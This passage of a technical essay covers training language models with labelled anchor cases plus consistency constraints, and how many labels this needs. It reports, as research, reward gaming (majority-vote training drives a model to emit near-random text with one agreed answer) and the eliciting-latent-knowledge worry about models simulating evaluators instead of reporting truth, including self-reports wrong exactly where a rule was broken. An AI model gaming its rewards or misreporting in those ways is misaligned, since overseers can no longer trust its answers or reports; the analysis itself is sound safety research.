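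In practice, the trainer may not know |C|, because counting the alternatives is hard in general. Takemura and colleagues proved that when a set of constraints allows shortcuts, finding the smallest repair is NP-hard. But the bound grows only with the logarithm of |C|. Overestimating |C| a thousandfold adds about 138 anchors at ε = 0.05, so a rough upper limit is good enough when the set is small.

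### Falsehoods confined to rare cases

The tolerance ε has a much stronger effect than the number of solutions. Consider just one false solution, which gives the right answer on 99% of cases and a wrong one on the remaining 1%. A random anchor fails to expose it with probability 0.99, and m anchors all fail with probability 0.99ᵐ. For a 95% chance of exposing it, this must be at most 0.05:

$$m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1,$$

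so the trainer needs 299 anchors. The other rows of the table use the same calculation.

| Share of cases the false solution gets wrong | Random anchors for a 95% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The 200 anchors calculated earlier would miss the 1% falsehood about 13% of the time. This is consistent with the bound, which with ε = 0.05 guarantees the rejection only of solutions that are wrong on more than 5% of cases. Reducing ε to 0.01 with the same 2¹⁰ solutions raises the bound to 993 anchors.

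Wrong labels further increase the number of anchors needed. The trainer can tell two solutions apart only on cases where they disagree, and if 20% of labels are wrong, it needs about 13 labels on such cases. If the solutions disagree on 1% of cases, collecting those 13 labels takes about 1,300 random anchors on average.

Whether a 1% falsehood matters depends on which cases it affects. A medical model might be right about everything except one dangerous combination of drugs. A model that reports on its own work might be accurate about routine tasks and wrong only when it has broken a rule. The tolerance ε counts all wrong answers equally, so a solution can fall within it and still contain nearly all the harm. The rarest falsehood worth excluding therefore determines how many random anchors the trainer needs. A lower rate of random checks, backed by penalties, may deter careless answers, but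 that is a different aim from identifying the true solution.

### When the truth breaks the constraints

The counting calculations all assume that the truth is among the coherent solutions. A single false constraint can remove it. If the trainer wrongly requires two statements to have the same answer, for example, every remaining solution is wrong about at least one of them. If the labels are correct and the list of solutions is short, enough anchors will reveal the problem by ruling out every candidate. But if some labels are wrong, no candidate will match perfectly anyway, so the trainer may keep the false solution that fits best.

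Balcan and Blum allow the truth to break the constraints on a known share t of cases. The trainer must then keep every candidate that breaks them on up to t + 2ε of cases, and this set may be far larger than the set of fully coherent candidates. The unlabelled sample must also be large enough to estimate violation rates accurately, not just to detect violations, so its size grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. For the 2¹⁰⁰ candidates above, it rises from 1,461 cases to about 59,000. If no candidate gets every label right, the number of labels also grows with 1/ε², and the guarantee only limits how much worse the chosen candidate can be than the best available one.

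Another of their examples shows how slightly wrong constraints can favour a solution that memorises the anchors. To put numbers on it, suppose there are 1,000 statements, 500 true and 500 false. Constraints require the same answer for any two true statements and for any two false ones, but another 25,000 constraints mistakenly require the same answer for a true statement and a false one. The trainer correctly labels ten true and ten false statements. A solution that marks only the ten labelled true statements as true, and everything else as false, matches all 20 anchors and breaks fewer than 10,000 constraints, while the correct solution breaks 25,000. But the memorising solution gets the other 490 true statements wrong.

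Training that minimises constraint violations while matching the anchors would favour the memorised solution. Balcan and Blum avoid this by first using the unlabelled data to group similar solutions and pick one representative from each group. This example has four representatives: the truth, its opposite, "everything is true" and "everything is false". The memorised solution is almost identical to "everything is false", which the ten true labels rule out. Their guarantee therefore applies to a learner that selects representatives first, a step that ordinary neural network training doesn't include.

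Mey and Loog collect further results on the damage wrong assumptions can do. In one, Krijthe and Loog (2018) study classifiers trained with a common type of loss. They show that, under mild conditions, there is always some labelling of the unlabelled cases for which a semi-supervised learner does worse on those cases than a learner trained only on the labelled ones. So a trainer can't be certain that adding constraints will help without knowing something about the true answers. A model trained on the same anchors without constraints would be a useful comparison.

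### When the anchors miss the cases that matter

The formulas also assume that the trainer draws anchors at random from the cases on which the model's accuracy matters. In practice, people label the cases they can check, and forecasts about next month resolve sooner than forecasts about 2050. A false solution that is right about every checkable question but wrong about the others will match any number of anchors drawn from the checkable ones.

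Undersampling has a similar but milder effect. Suppose a falsehood affects 1% of the cases the model will meet, but those cases are ten times rarer among the anchors. The table's 0.1% row then applies, and the number of anchors needed rises from 299 to 2,995. The trainer may not know this has happened, because estimating how rare the cases are requires recognising them.

If a simple model has only a few adjustable numbers, getting it right on easy cases can force it to be right on hard ones too. A large language model can behave differently on different kinds of input, so it can learn one rule for short problems with textbook answers and another for open-ended research questions. This can happen without any intention to deceive, if training rewards correct answers on one kind of question and only agreement on the other.

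### When the model can represent almost anything

A capable model also weakens the finite bound, because the set of solutions becomes enormous. Suppose the questions that matter are a million yes-or-no questions, and constraints tie them into 100,000 separate groups of ten. If the model can represent every coherent combination of answers, there are 2^100,000 solutions, and at ε = δ = 0.05 the formula gives about 1.39 million anchors, which is more than the number of labels needed to cover every question. Even with perfectly placed anchors, a model that guesses on every unanchored group needs anchors in 90,000 of the groups to reduce its expected error to 5%.

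The driving task from the previous section, with its 7⁷ possible readings, has the same problem on a smaller scale. A concept label for one of the seven combinations that require a stop fixes the reading of only that combination, so it divides the total by seven. After labelling six of the combinations, seven readings remain, six of them wrong. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* likewise concludes from its general formula that labels can dramatically reduce the number of false solutions, but that ruling out all of them takes a lot of labelling.

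Pretrained models often need far fewer labels than this, because training reaches some solutions more readily than others. A version of Balcan and Blum's bound can account for this by ranking the solutions before the trainer sees any labels and replacing |C| with the position of the solution that the learner picks. At ε = δ = 0.05, about 200 anchors are enough if the truth is in 1,000th place, however many solutions come after it, and about 13,900 are enough if it is in place 2^1,000. A trainer who doubts one ranking can alternate between it and a second one. The truth's position is then at most double its position in the better ranking, which adds fewer than 20 anchors. But nobody can write out such a ranking for a language model, and its training does not go through solutions in order. If training reaches a popular misconception more readily than the truth, the anchors have to overcome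 that preference.

Recent experiments suggest that the truth often ranks high on problems with checkable answers. They use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when its final answer matches a known correct one. Versions without labels instead reward agreement, such as with the majority of the model's own attempts. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) notes that several research groups have found such training prone to instability or even collapse. *TraPO* (2025) mixes in labelled problems, whose rewards don't depend on agreement, to keep training from reinforcing consistent but wrong answers. In a comparison reported in *DE-Venus* (2026), the best method with labels for 10% of the training problems did better than the baseline trained with labels for all of them.

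This is encouraging, but it doesn't make 10% a general rule. Picking the best of several methods inflates the result, and the comparison covers only training with no labels, 10% of them or all of them, so the smallest sufficient share could be lower. The theory also gives no reason to set the number of anchors as a percentage of the questions. If the constraints leave the same solutions and the tolerance stays the same, adding a million unlabelled questions of the same kind doesn't increase the number of anchors needed, though adding a new kind of question that no constraint connects to the old ones does.

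## Choosing which cases to anchor

Most of the calculations so far assume that the trainer draws anchors at random from the target cases, meaning the ones the model will be used on, but a trainer can also choose which cases to label. The same budget could pay for many labels on easy cases, a few labels on hard cases that take an expert days to settle, or labels on a random sample of the target cases.

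| Anchors | Cost per label | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many easy cases | Low | Teaching the task and telling a solution from its mirror image | Several rival solutions may get all of them right |
| A few chosen hard cases | High | Separating particular rivals | No estimate of the overall error rate |
| Random target cases | As high as the target cases are hard | Estimating the error rate | May contain few cases on which the rivals differ |

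Randomly sampled anchors can bound the model's error rate without any theory of how the model might go wrong. By the earlier calculation, 299 correct answers out of 299 give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. Anchors picked for being easy or interesting don't support this claim.

Labelled cases in the wrong proportions can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose model X gets 95% of ordinary questions and 40% of misleading ones right, while model Y gets 80% and 60%. If 40% of the labelled questions are misleading, X scores 73% and Y scores 72%. If 80% of the questions in use are misleading, X scores 51% and Y scores 64%. In *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, 40–50% of the labelled items were misleading, compared with 80% of the test questions. Giving the misleading items more weight corrects the proportions but makes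 the estimate noisier.

### Label where the remaining solutions disagree

To find the true solution quickly, the trainer should label cases on which the remaining coherent solutions disagree, ideally those that split the solutions most evenly.

Suppose a program has 15 successive versions, and a bug, once introduced, stays in every later version. There are 16 coherent solutions, because the bug may have entered at any version or never. Checking version 8 leaves eight solutions whether or not it has the bug, and three more checks that each halve the remaining solutions leave one. Version 1 may be the shortest and easiest to check, but if it is clean, as expected, the label rules out only one solution.

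If a share p of the remaining solutions answers "yes" to a case, a correct label rules out at least the smaller of p and 1 − p, so the best case to label has p close to one half. The trainer can also give plausible solutions more weight and consider the cost of each label. When two solutions differ on 1% of cases, one correct label on such a case is enough to rule one out, while random selection would need 299 anchors for a 95% chance of including such a case. The gain is smaller when many false solutions each fail on a different rare case that all the others get right, because each label then rules out only one of them.

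Chosen anchors are also more sensitive to wrong labels. If each label in the bug search is wrong 20% of the time, all four are right only 41% of the time, so the trainer has to repeat the checks. The cases on which solutions disagree are often also the hardest for people. If every remaining solution makes the same mistake, disagreement won't reveal it, so the trainer still needs some random anchors.

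Nobody can list all the solutions available to a language model, so practical methods use substitutes. One is to train several models from different random starting points and label the cases on which they differ. Another is uncertainty sampling, which labels the cases where one model's probability is closest to 50%. *Optimal Budgeted Adaptation of Large Language Models* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a confidence test to decide which labels to request. It proves that the model's total shortfall against the best available policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of labels. The proof assumes a linear relationship that a real language model may not follow.

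The method in *ACT as Human* (2025) looks for suspect labels instead of uncertain cases. A language model labels every case, then acts as a critic and checks its own labels for errors, and people correct the ones it flags. With a perfect critic, people would only need to review as many cases as there were wrong labels. The real critic missed some errors, but raising the human review budget by a further 10% nearly removed the resulting loss of accuracy on four of six datasets.

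Uncertainty sampling and self-criticism both depend on the model being somewhat uncertain about its mistakes. If training has made the model highly confident in a false solution, its answers won't be near 50%, and self-criticism is unlikely to flag them. Disagreement between separately trained models has a similar weakness, because they may all learn whichever concept is most salient.

### Why easy labels may fail

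In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each plan and chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake looks as good on video as one that protects it. But to predict the video correctly, the system must represent the replacement internally. They therefore suggest adding a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and training it on plans simple enough for people to label with confidence.

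At least two reporters would give perfect answers in training. A direct translator reports what the system represents as having happened. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the video. On easy cases the person is right, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. If a later plan hides a theft from the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

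Adding more easy labels cannot separate the human simulator from the direct translator. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator, because it reproduces them while training penalises the direct translator for being right.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this argument into two theorems. They concern a model whose answers earn the highest possible training reward under every change of circumstances. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, the model must simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong elsewhere, training may still produce a model that simulates the evaluator. In one example, engineers correctly label simple pieces of code. A model trained on those labels may learn to recognise correct code, or it may learn to recognise code that an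 engineer would call correct, which can include code with subtle faults.

The second theorem covers only training methods that don't favour one equally capable model over another. Real training may favour the truth, as it seems to have done in the mathematics experiments of Wen and colleagues. The theorem therefore shows that perfect labels on easy cases don't guarantee an honest model, but it doesn't estimate how often they will fail to produce one.

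### Cases where informed people were wrong

Anchor cases can separate truth from human belief only if informed people were wrong and the truth came out later, such as a security flaw that reviewers missed and attackers then exploited, or a forecast that specialists agreed on and that failed. The people whose beliefs the model might be simulating must also not know the correction. For example, doctors once blamed most stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but later learned that a bacterium causes many of them. A question about ulcers no longer distinguishes a model that reports the truth from one that simulates today's doctors, because both answer correctly.

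If the trainer used only cases where the experts were wrong, a model could match every label by contradicting expert opinion whenever a question looks hard. The trainer therefore also needs hard cases where the experts were right.

| What the model has learned to report | Easy cases | Hard cases, experts right | Hard cases, experts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is true | Right | Right | Right |
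| What informed people believe | Right | Right | Wrong |
| The opposite of expert opinion on hard cases | Right | Wrong | Right |

Forecasts need many such cases, since one surprising outcome is weak evidence that the specialists' probability was wrong.

Trainers can also create these cases. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the watchers would get some of these cases wrong, but one that simulates a more careful watcher, who checks for every trick a person could devise, would get them right. Even that reporter would miss a theft that relies on physics no human understands. Because they want a method that works in the worst case, they conclude that better data alone isn't enough. A less demanding trainer might accept a simulator of very careful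 experts for many tasks, since it would already improve on the available raters.

Consistency constraints may help here. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some plans share a feature that looks harmless but helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans, the system predicts a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the diamond is really protected, so the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person who doesn't understand the feature thinks that tampering and protection are equally likely explanations. A human simulator therefore reports tampering in 25% of all the videos, protection in 25%, and both in only 0.5%. If the two were independent, both would occur in about 6%. The direct translator reports tampering in 49%, protection in 1%, and both in 0.5%, which is consistent with independence.

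Penalising this strange negative correlation would favour the direct translator without using any labels. But Christiano and colleagues describe how a more elaborate simulator could adjust its answers to produce the right correlations. Another approach, reviewed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, tests whether a second model can use the reporter's activations to predict what people will believe. If it can, the reporter may be simulating people.

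### Easy labels under three stress conditions

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested how well easy labels and consistency work on language models, separately and together. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open model family from 2024. Each method used unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier one, or both. For the probes, the easy task was comparing numbers.

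Their main hybrid trained a probe on a weighted sum of the Contrast-Consistent Search loss on the unlabelled hard cases and an ordinary supervised loss on the labelled number comparisons. They hoped that the consistency loss would find concepts that matter in the hard task and that the easy labels would exclude the wrong ones. Another hybrid combined 128 or 256 unsupervised probes and gave more weight to those that did well on the number comparisons.

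The first stress condition added a salient feature unrelated to the truth. Canavan and colleagues gave the 8B model two solutions to a school mathematics problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was better. When they added a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Changing the punctuation of one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense usually lowered it by less than two.

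The number comparisons contain no professor's remark, so their labels can't distinguish truth from the opinion of an apparent expert. A probe that partly follows the professor can therefore fit every easy label, which may explain why those labels offered so little protection. By the disagreement rule, a few mathematics problems with a mistaken professor would be better anchors. But to choose them, the trainer must know about the misleading feature, and the experiment deliberately gave the methods no information about it.

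The hybrids were also unreliable on other salient features. Combining probes along the main directions of variation in the model's activations avoided the confusion between factual correctness and political leaning seen in the other methods. But when the prompt asked whether comments were sexually explicit, these combinations still tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely.

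### Rare malicious scripts and questions without answers

The second stress condition was an unbalanced training set. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a dummy malware file. In the training data, 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a higher safety score than a randomly chosen malicious one, counting ties as half. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

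Easy labels can transfer surprisingly well, but this depends on the model. With the 70B model, the probe trained only on easy labels from number comparisons reached an AUROC of 0.87. No other method exceeded 0.75 when 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, so adding the consistency loss to the easy labels made the result worse. With the 8B model, the easy labels alone gave only 0.67, although Contrast-Consistent Search could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

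An AUROC of 0.87 also leaves many false alarms when malicious sequences are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 sequences are malicious, and the scores of malicious and safe sequences follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 80 of the malicious sequences would also flag about 2,200 safe ones. At an AUROC of 0.67, a threshold that catches 80 would flag about 5,800 safe ones.

The scripts may also have contained clues unrelated to safety. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, attributes some of the poor results on balanced data to salient features such as answer length. A weaker model wrote a command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A probe might have picked up this difference in style, so the 0.87 may overstate how well it detected malice.

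Unbalanced data did less damage in mathematics. Contrast-Consistent Search worked about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right.

The third condition mixed mathematics problems with political value judgements that have no objective answer. A good method would give the value judgements intermediate scores. Some methods ranked the mathematics answers well, with AUROC above 0.8, but were about as confident on the political claims. One prompting method classified every politically liberal answer as correct. A model can't learn when to be unsure from the number comparisons, because they all have definite answers. To teach this, the anchors must include questions whose correct label is "uncertain".

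The combined methods sometimes did better than their components, but none did so reliably across the three conditions. Canavan and colleagues tested prompts and probes but did not fine-tune the models. They also did not test methods in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels, more sophisticated consistency rules, or models that deliberately resist such methods. Their results give reason for caution about small classifiers trained on easy labels, but the same combination may work better or worse when training changes the whole model.

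### Splitting a budget between quality and quantity

A trainer can get cheap labels by using easy cases or by buying quick, unreliable labels on the target cases. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied the second option in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, pricing a good label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. A small language model supplied the weak labels. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the weak labels, then on the good ones, and looked for the best split between the two at each budget. The table gives averages over three yes-or-no tasks.

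| Budget | Best accuracy | Weak labels as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

With a budget of $257, the best mixture had about nine weak labels for every good one, which split the spending almost evenly between the two kinds. Weak labels were useful until the model had learned most of what it could from them, after which good labels were worth their higher price. Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a test of general knowledge, 256 to 1,024 good labels were enough to elicit most of a 70B model's knowledge, but they didn't reliably do the same for the 8B model.

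Mallen and Belrose also tried using uncertainty sampling to choose which examples got the good labels. It raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a budget of $257 and made no difference at the two larger budgets. The gain is about the size of the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence for choosing cases this way. They did not test models that need to be more than 99% accurate, for which rare cases matter most.

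Later work has found a similar pattern with labels from related tasks. *How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on text in African languages. When labelled news from other African languages was added, the first 25 to 100 labels in the target language worked as well as several times that many without it. Beyond a few hundred target labels, the extra data lowered accuracy. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) reports that small models can be used to find a good split of a larger model's annotation budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This would make it affordable to test several splits before buying most of the labels.

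These studies measure average accuracy, so their exchange rates don't apply to anchors that must separate truth from human belief. A label can't help separate them if they agree on that case. A trainer with 400 expert labels might use 299 on random target cases to check for a 1% error rate, and the other 101 on cases where the remaining solutions disagree. Easy labels would come from a separate, cheaper source, and the trainer could stop buying them once the model had learned the task.

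## Combining the consistency loss with the anchor loss

The most direct way to train on anchors and constraints together is to add the two losses:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{cons}}(\theta).$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The anchor loss is the average error on the anchors, such as the Brier score for resolved forecasts. The consistency loss is the average violation over groups of related questions, and λ sets its weight. Canavan and colleagues' main hybrid had this form. Averages are safer than totals because, with 300 anchors and 300,000 constraint groups, summing the raw losses would have the same effect as setting λ to 1,000.

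If every label and constraint is correct, the true answers minimise both losses, so they also minimise the combined loss for any weight λ. The weight changes which answers are best only if a label is wrong, a constraint is false, or the model can't satisfy all the labels and constraints at once.

### Three ways to impose a constraint

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to add consistency to an ordinary training objective, and the anchor loss can serve as that objective. They score each group of answers with a function φ, which is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 otherwise.

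With a hard constraint, the trainer looks for the lowest anchor loss among models that never break the consistency rule. Gradient-based training adjusts a model in small steps and is poorly suited to an all-or-nothing requirement, so developers usually enforce hard constraints when the model is in use. The software samples answers to several related questions and discards any combination that breaks the rule. This takes extra computation for every answer and leaves the model unchanged.

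A penalty allows violations but increases the loss when they occur, as in the joint loss above. The trainer can apply it through reinforcement learning by giving every answer in a group the same reward φ. Pres and colleagues compare this to a cooperative game with a separate player for each question. They also suggest a simpler variant that holds one answer fixed while adjusting the other, then switches their roles.

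Posterior regularization looks for the consistent distribution of answers that is closest to the model's own, and then moves the model towards it:

$$\min_\theta\left[L_{\text{anchor}}(\theta)+\min_{q\in Q}\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)\right].$$

Q is the set of distributions that satisfy the constraint, p_θ is the model's distribution, and the KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. The paper prints this term with a plus sign inside a maximisation, but its explanation makes clear that training should reduce the divergence. In practice, researchers usually sample answers from the model, discard the inconsistent groups, and fine-tune it on the rest.

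This filtering suits questions with definite answers, but it distorts forecasts. Suppose a model answers "yes" to A 70% of the time and to not-A 30% of the time, so its probabilities are already coherent. If it answers the two questions separately, it accepts A and rejects not-A in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases, and does the reverse in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The filter discards the other 42%. The model accepts A in 49/58 of the remaining pairs, so fine-tuning on them would raise its probability for A from 70% to 84%. Another round would raise it to 97%. For forecasts, the constraint should therefore apply to the model's stated probabilities, not to sampled yes-or-no answers.

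Pres and colleagues warn that consistency training can end at a degenerate fixed point, where the answers are consistent but useless and further training doesn't change them. For example, a model can avoid contradicting itself by becoming so cautious that it never commits to anything. They propose either training for consistency jointly with standard objectives that reward helpful, specific answers, or adding consistency training afterwards with a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model.

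The paper argues for both remedies but doesn't test them. They should discourage a model from refusing every question, but neither checks answers against the truth. Human raters can reward a specific but false answer, and a model that stays close to its pretrained version keeps the misconceptions it already had, so anchors are still needed to correct these errors.

### When two anchors conflict

Suppose the trainer has one label for statement A and another for its negation, and both labels say "true". One of them must be wrong. If a and b are the model's probabilities for the two statements, the joint loss is

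$$(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2+\lambda(a+b-1)^2 .$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to a is zero, which gives (a − 1) + λ(a + b − 1) = 0. The loss treats a and b alike, so they are equal, and solving for them gives

$$a=b=\frac{1+\lambda}{1+2\lambda}.$$

| λ | Probability for A and for not-A | Sum of the two | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.05 | 0.48 |
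| Approaching infinity | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Without the consistency term, the model matches both labels and contradicts itself. With any positive λ, the loss can't reach zero, which shows that something is wrong. But the constraint doesn't show which label is bad, so training moves both predictions equally. The average squared error against the truth falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as λ grows, but a model that answered 50% to everything would also score 0.25.

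The trainer needs information about the labels to settle the conflict. If the label on A comes from a more reliable source, the trainer can give it a weight of w, and the answer for A then approaches w/(w + 1) as λ grows. A weight of 3 gives 75% for A and 25% for not-A. Adding a second label that marks a paraphrase of A as true has the same effect as w = 2 and gives 67% for A. The trainer can also ask an expert to recheck the two conflicting labels, which takes much less work than rechecking all of them.

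### Anchors memorised as exceptions

Both losses can also be low when the model has learned almost nothing from an anchor. Suppose a model wrongly rejects a claim in each of ten wordings, and the trainer labels one wording "true". A large model can learn to accept that wording while still rejecting the other nine. The anchor loss is then zero, and the measured consistency loss is also zero unless training compares the anchored wording with one of the others.

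Randomly sampled pairs of questions rarely include an anchor. With 1,000 anchors among a million questions, only about 0.2% of pairs do. If each training step uses 64 pairs, an anchored pair comes up about once in eight steps.

The remedy is to place every anchor inside constraint groups and sample those groups throughout training. For each anchor, the trainer generates paraphrases, a negation and some consequences, then applies both losses to the whole group. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that is taught that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan. The model should then also reject the statement that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period, rather than just memorise a single sentence. The example fact is false, since Japan still has an emperor, so it also illustrates the risk that constraint groups spread a wrong label as readily as a correct one.

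A penalty on the difference between two answers moves both of them, so the wrong answers to the other nine wordings pull the anchored answer back toward them. If the consistency loss is the average squared difference between the anchored answer and the others, and the others are all still at 0, then with λ = 1 the anchored answer settles at 0.5 until they move. The trainer can avoid this by holding the anchored answer fixed in the consistency loss, so that this loss changes only the other answers.

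Raising λ doesn't help if the constraints favour the exception. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements and 25,000 false constraints, the memorising solution matched every anchor and broke fewer constraints than the truth did, so its joint loss is lower for every positive λ.

### Making a forecaster more consistent

Forecasting can test how much consistency achieves without an anchor. Fluri and colleagues (2023) measured each kind of inconsistency on its own scale, which made the measurements hard to compare or combine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures every kind in money. It treats a model's probabilities as prices in a betting market and calculates the arbitrage, which is the guaranteed profit a trader could make by exploiting the contradictions.

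In their market, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ earns log(p′/p) dollars if it happens and log((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. For forecasts f of an event and g of its negation, the largest guaranteed profit is

$$V=-2\log\left(\sqrt{f(1-g)}+\sqrt{(1-f)g}\right).$$

If a model gives a 70% chance of a recession and a 50% chance of no recession, the best trade against those forecasts moves them to 60.4% and 39.6% and earns about 4 cents whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of at least 1 cent as a failure. A trader would earn roughly that much from forecasts of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite. The measure is stricter near certainty. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points more or less than 100%, but they earn the trader almost 6 cents.

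They applied ten rules to forecasts from eight language models from 2024, some with written reasoning and some without. They could also compute Brier scores because the questions, taken from forecasting websites and news articles, had all resolved by September 2024. Forecasters with fewer violations tended to be more accurate. Averaged over all ten rules, the correlation between guaranteed profit and Brier score was 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions.

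The conditional rule, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), was the best single predictor, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. The negation rule was much less useful. Its correlation was 0.60 on the website questions but −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that broke the rule more tended to be slightly more accurate.

These correlations rest on at most 14 forecasters, after Paleka and colleagues excluded those that did worse than always answering 50%. With 14 independent forecasters, a correlation of 0.49 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.81. The correlations may also arise because better models are better at both consistency and forecasting. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for consistency.

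A correlation across models also doesn't show that making one model more consistent will make it more accurate. To test this, Paleka and colleagues built ArbitrageForecaster, a program that corrects another forecaster's answers. It takes a question, generates logically related ones, asks the base forecaster for the probability of each, and returns the price that the arbitrage trader would set. They used GPT-4o-mini as the base forecaster and did not train it.

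Correcting forecasts with a rule doesn't guarantee that they will then satisfy that rule. If three successive paraphrases of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, pairing each with the next gives about 55% for the first and 65% for the second. Paleka and colleagues therefore applied the correction up to four times. Using all ten rules would have taken 49 model calls per question in a single round and cost about $2,500 per question in four nested rounds, so they tested only three: negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. Expected evidence requires P(A) to be the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B), weighted by the probabilities of B and not-B. The table shows the results on the news questions after four corrections.

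| Rule used for correction | Failures on that rule, before and after | Failures on the conditional rule | Average profit over ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88% | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 43% to 9% | 96% | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 27% to 3% | 95% | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Negation and paraphrase | 43% to 6%; 27% to 2% | 98% | 0.031 | 0.202 |
| Expected evidence | 27% to 20% | 87% | 0.017 | 0.173 |

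Every correction reduced violations of its own rule but didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules. Correcting for negation raised failures on the rule for "A and B" from 20% to 65%. Accuracy got worse in both rows that involve negation and slightly better in the other two, so the paper's opening claim that greater consistency does not improve forecasting is stronger than its results support.

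The conflict between two anchors suggests why the negation correction might reduce accuracy. If a model gives a correct 90% for an event but a poorly estimated 50% for its negation, the correction moves the 90% to 75%. If the event happens, the Brier score rises from 0.01 to about 0.06. The correction for expected evidence instead involves asking the model about new considerations and combining several estimates, which may explain why it did better. Paleka and colleagues had expected it to help but consider their evidence on this unclear.

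They also consider training a model to reduce these violations, but warn that it could learn to score well on consistency without becoming more accurate. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything satisfies the paraphrase, negation and expected-evidence rules. It fails the conditional rule, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5, and the trader earns about 7 cents. They therefore suggest randomly sampling rules for each question during training, or having an adversary generate the checks the model is most likely to fail. Scoring resolved forecasts would also penalize uninformative answers, whichever rules the trainer chooses.

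### When agreement earns the reward

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems can take training for agreement much further. Majority-vote training, as in the widely used *TTRL*, gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that matches the model's most common answer, so it works like a consistency loss across repeated attempts at the same problem.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 attempts at each problem. On two of their three training sets, it reached about the same peak accuracy as training on correct answers. On the third, a collection of 17,398 competition problems called DAPO, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy achieved with correct answers, and then collapsed.

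The reward rose sharply while accuracy collapsed, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which guarantees full agreement among its attempts. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model trained on science questions. In its reasoning, the model worked out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and it derived a correct formula for how fast a wheel can turn, but it answered 0 to both questions. All its attempts agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward.

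*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result for a single problem. If training always rewards the answer that was most likely at the start, the probability of that answer approaches 1, whether or not it is correct. A model that gives the right answer 35% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time would end up always giving the wrong one.

But a model doesn't learn each problem separately. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how each problem in a batch contributes to the model's parameter update. At typical batch sizes, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for their main model, the majority was wrong on 76 problems, but the update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them.

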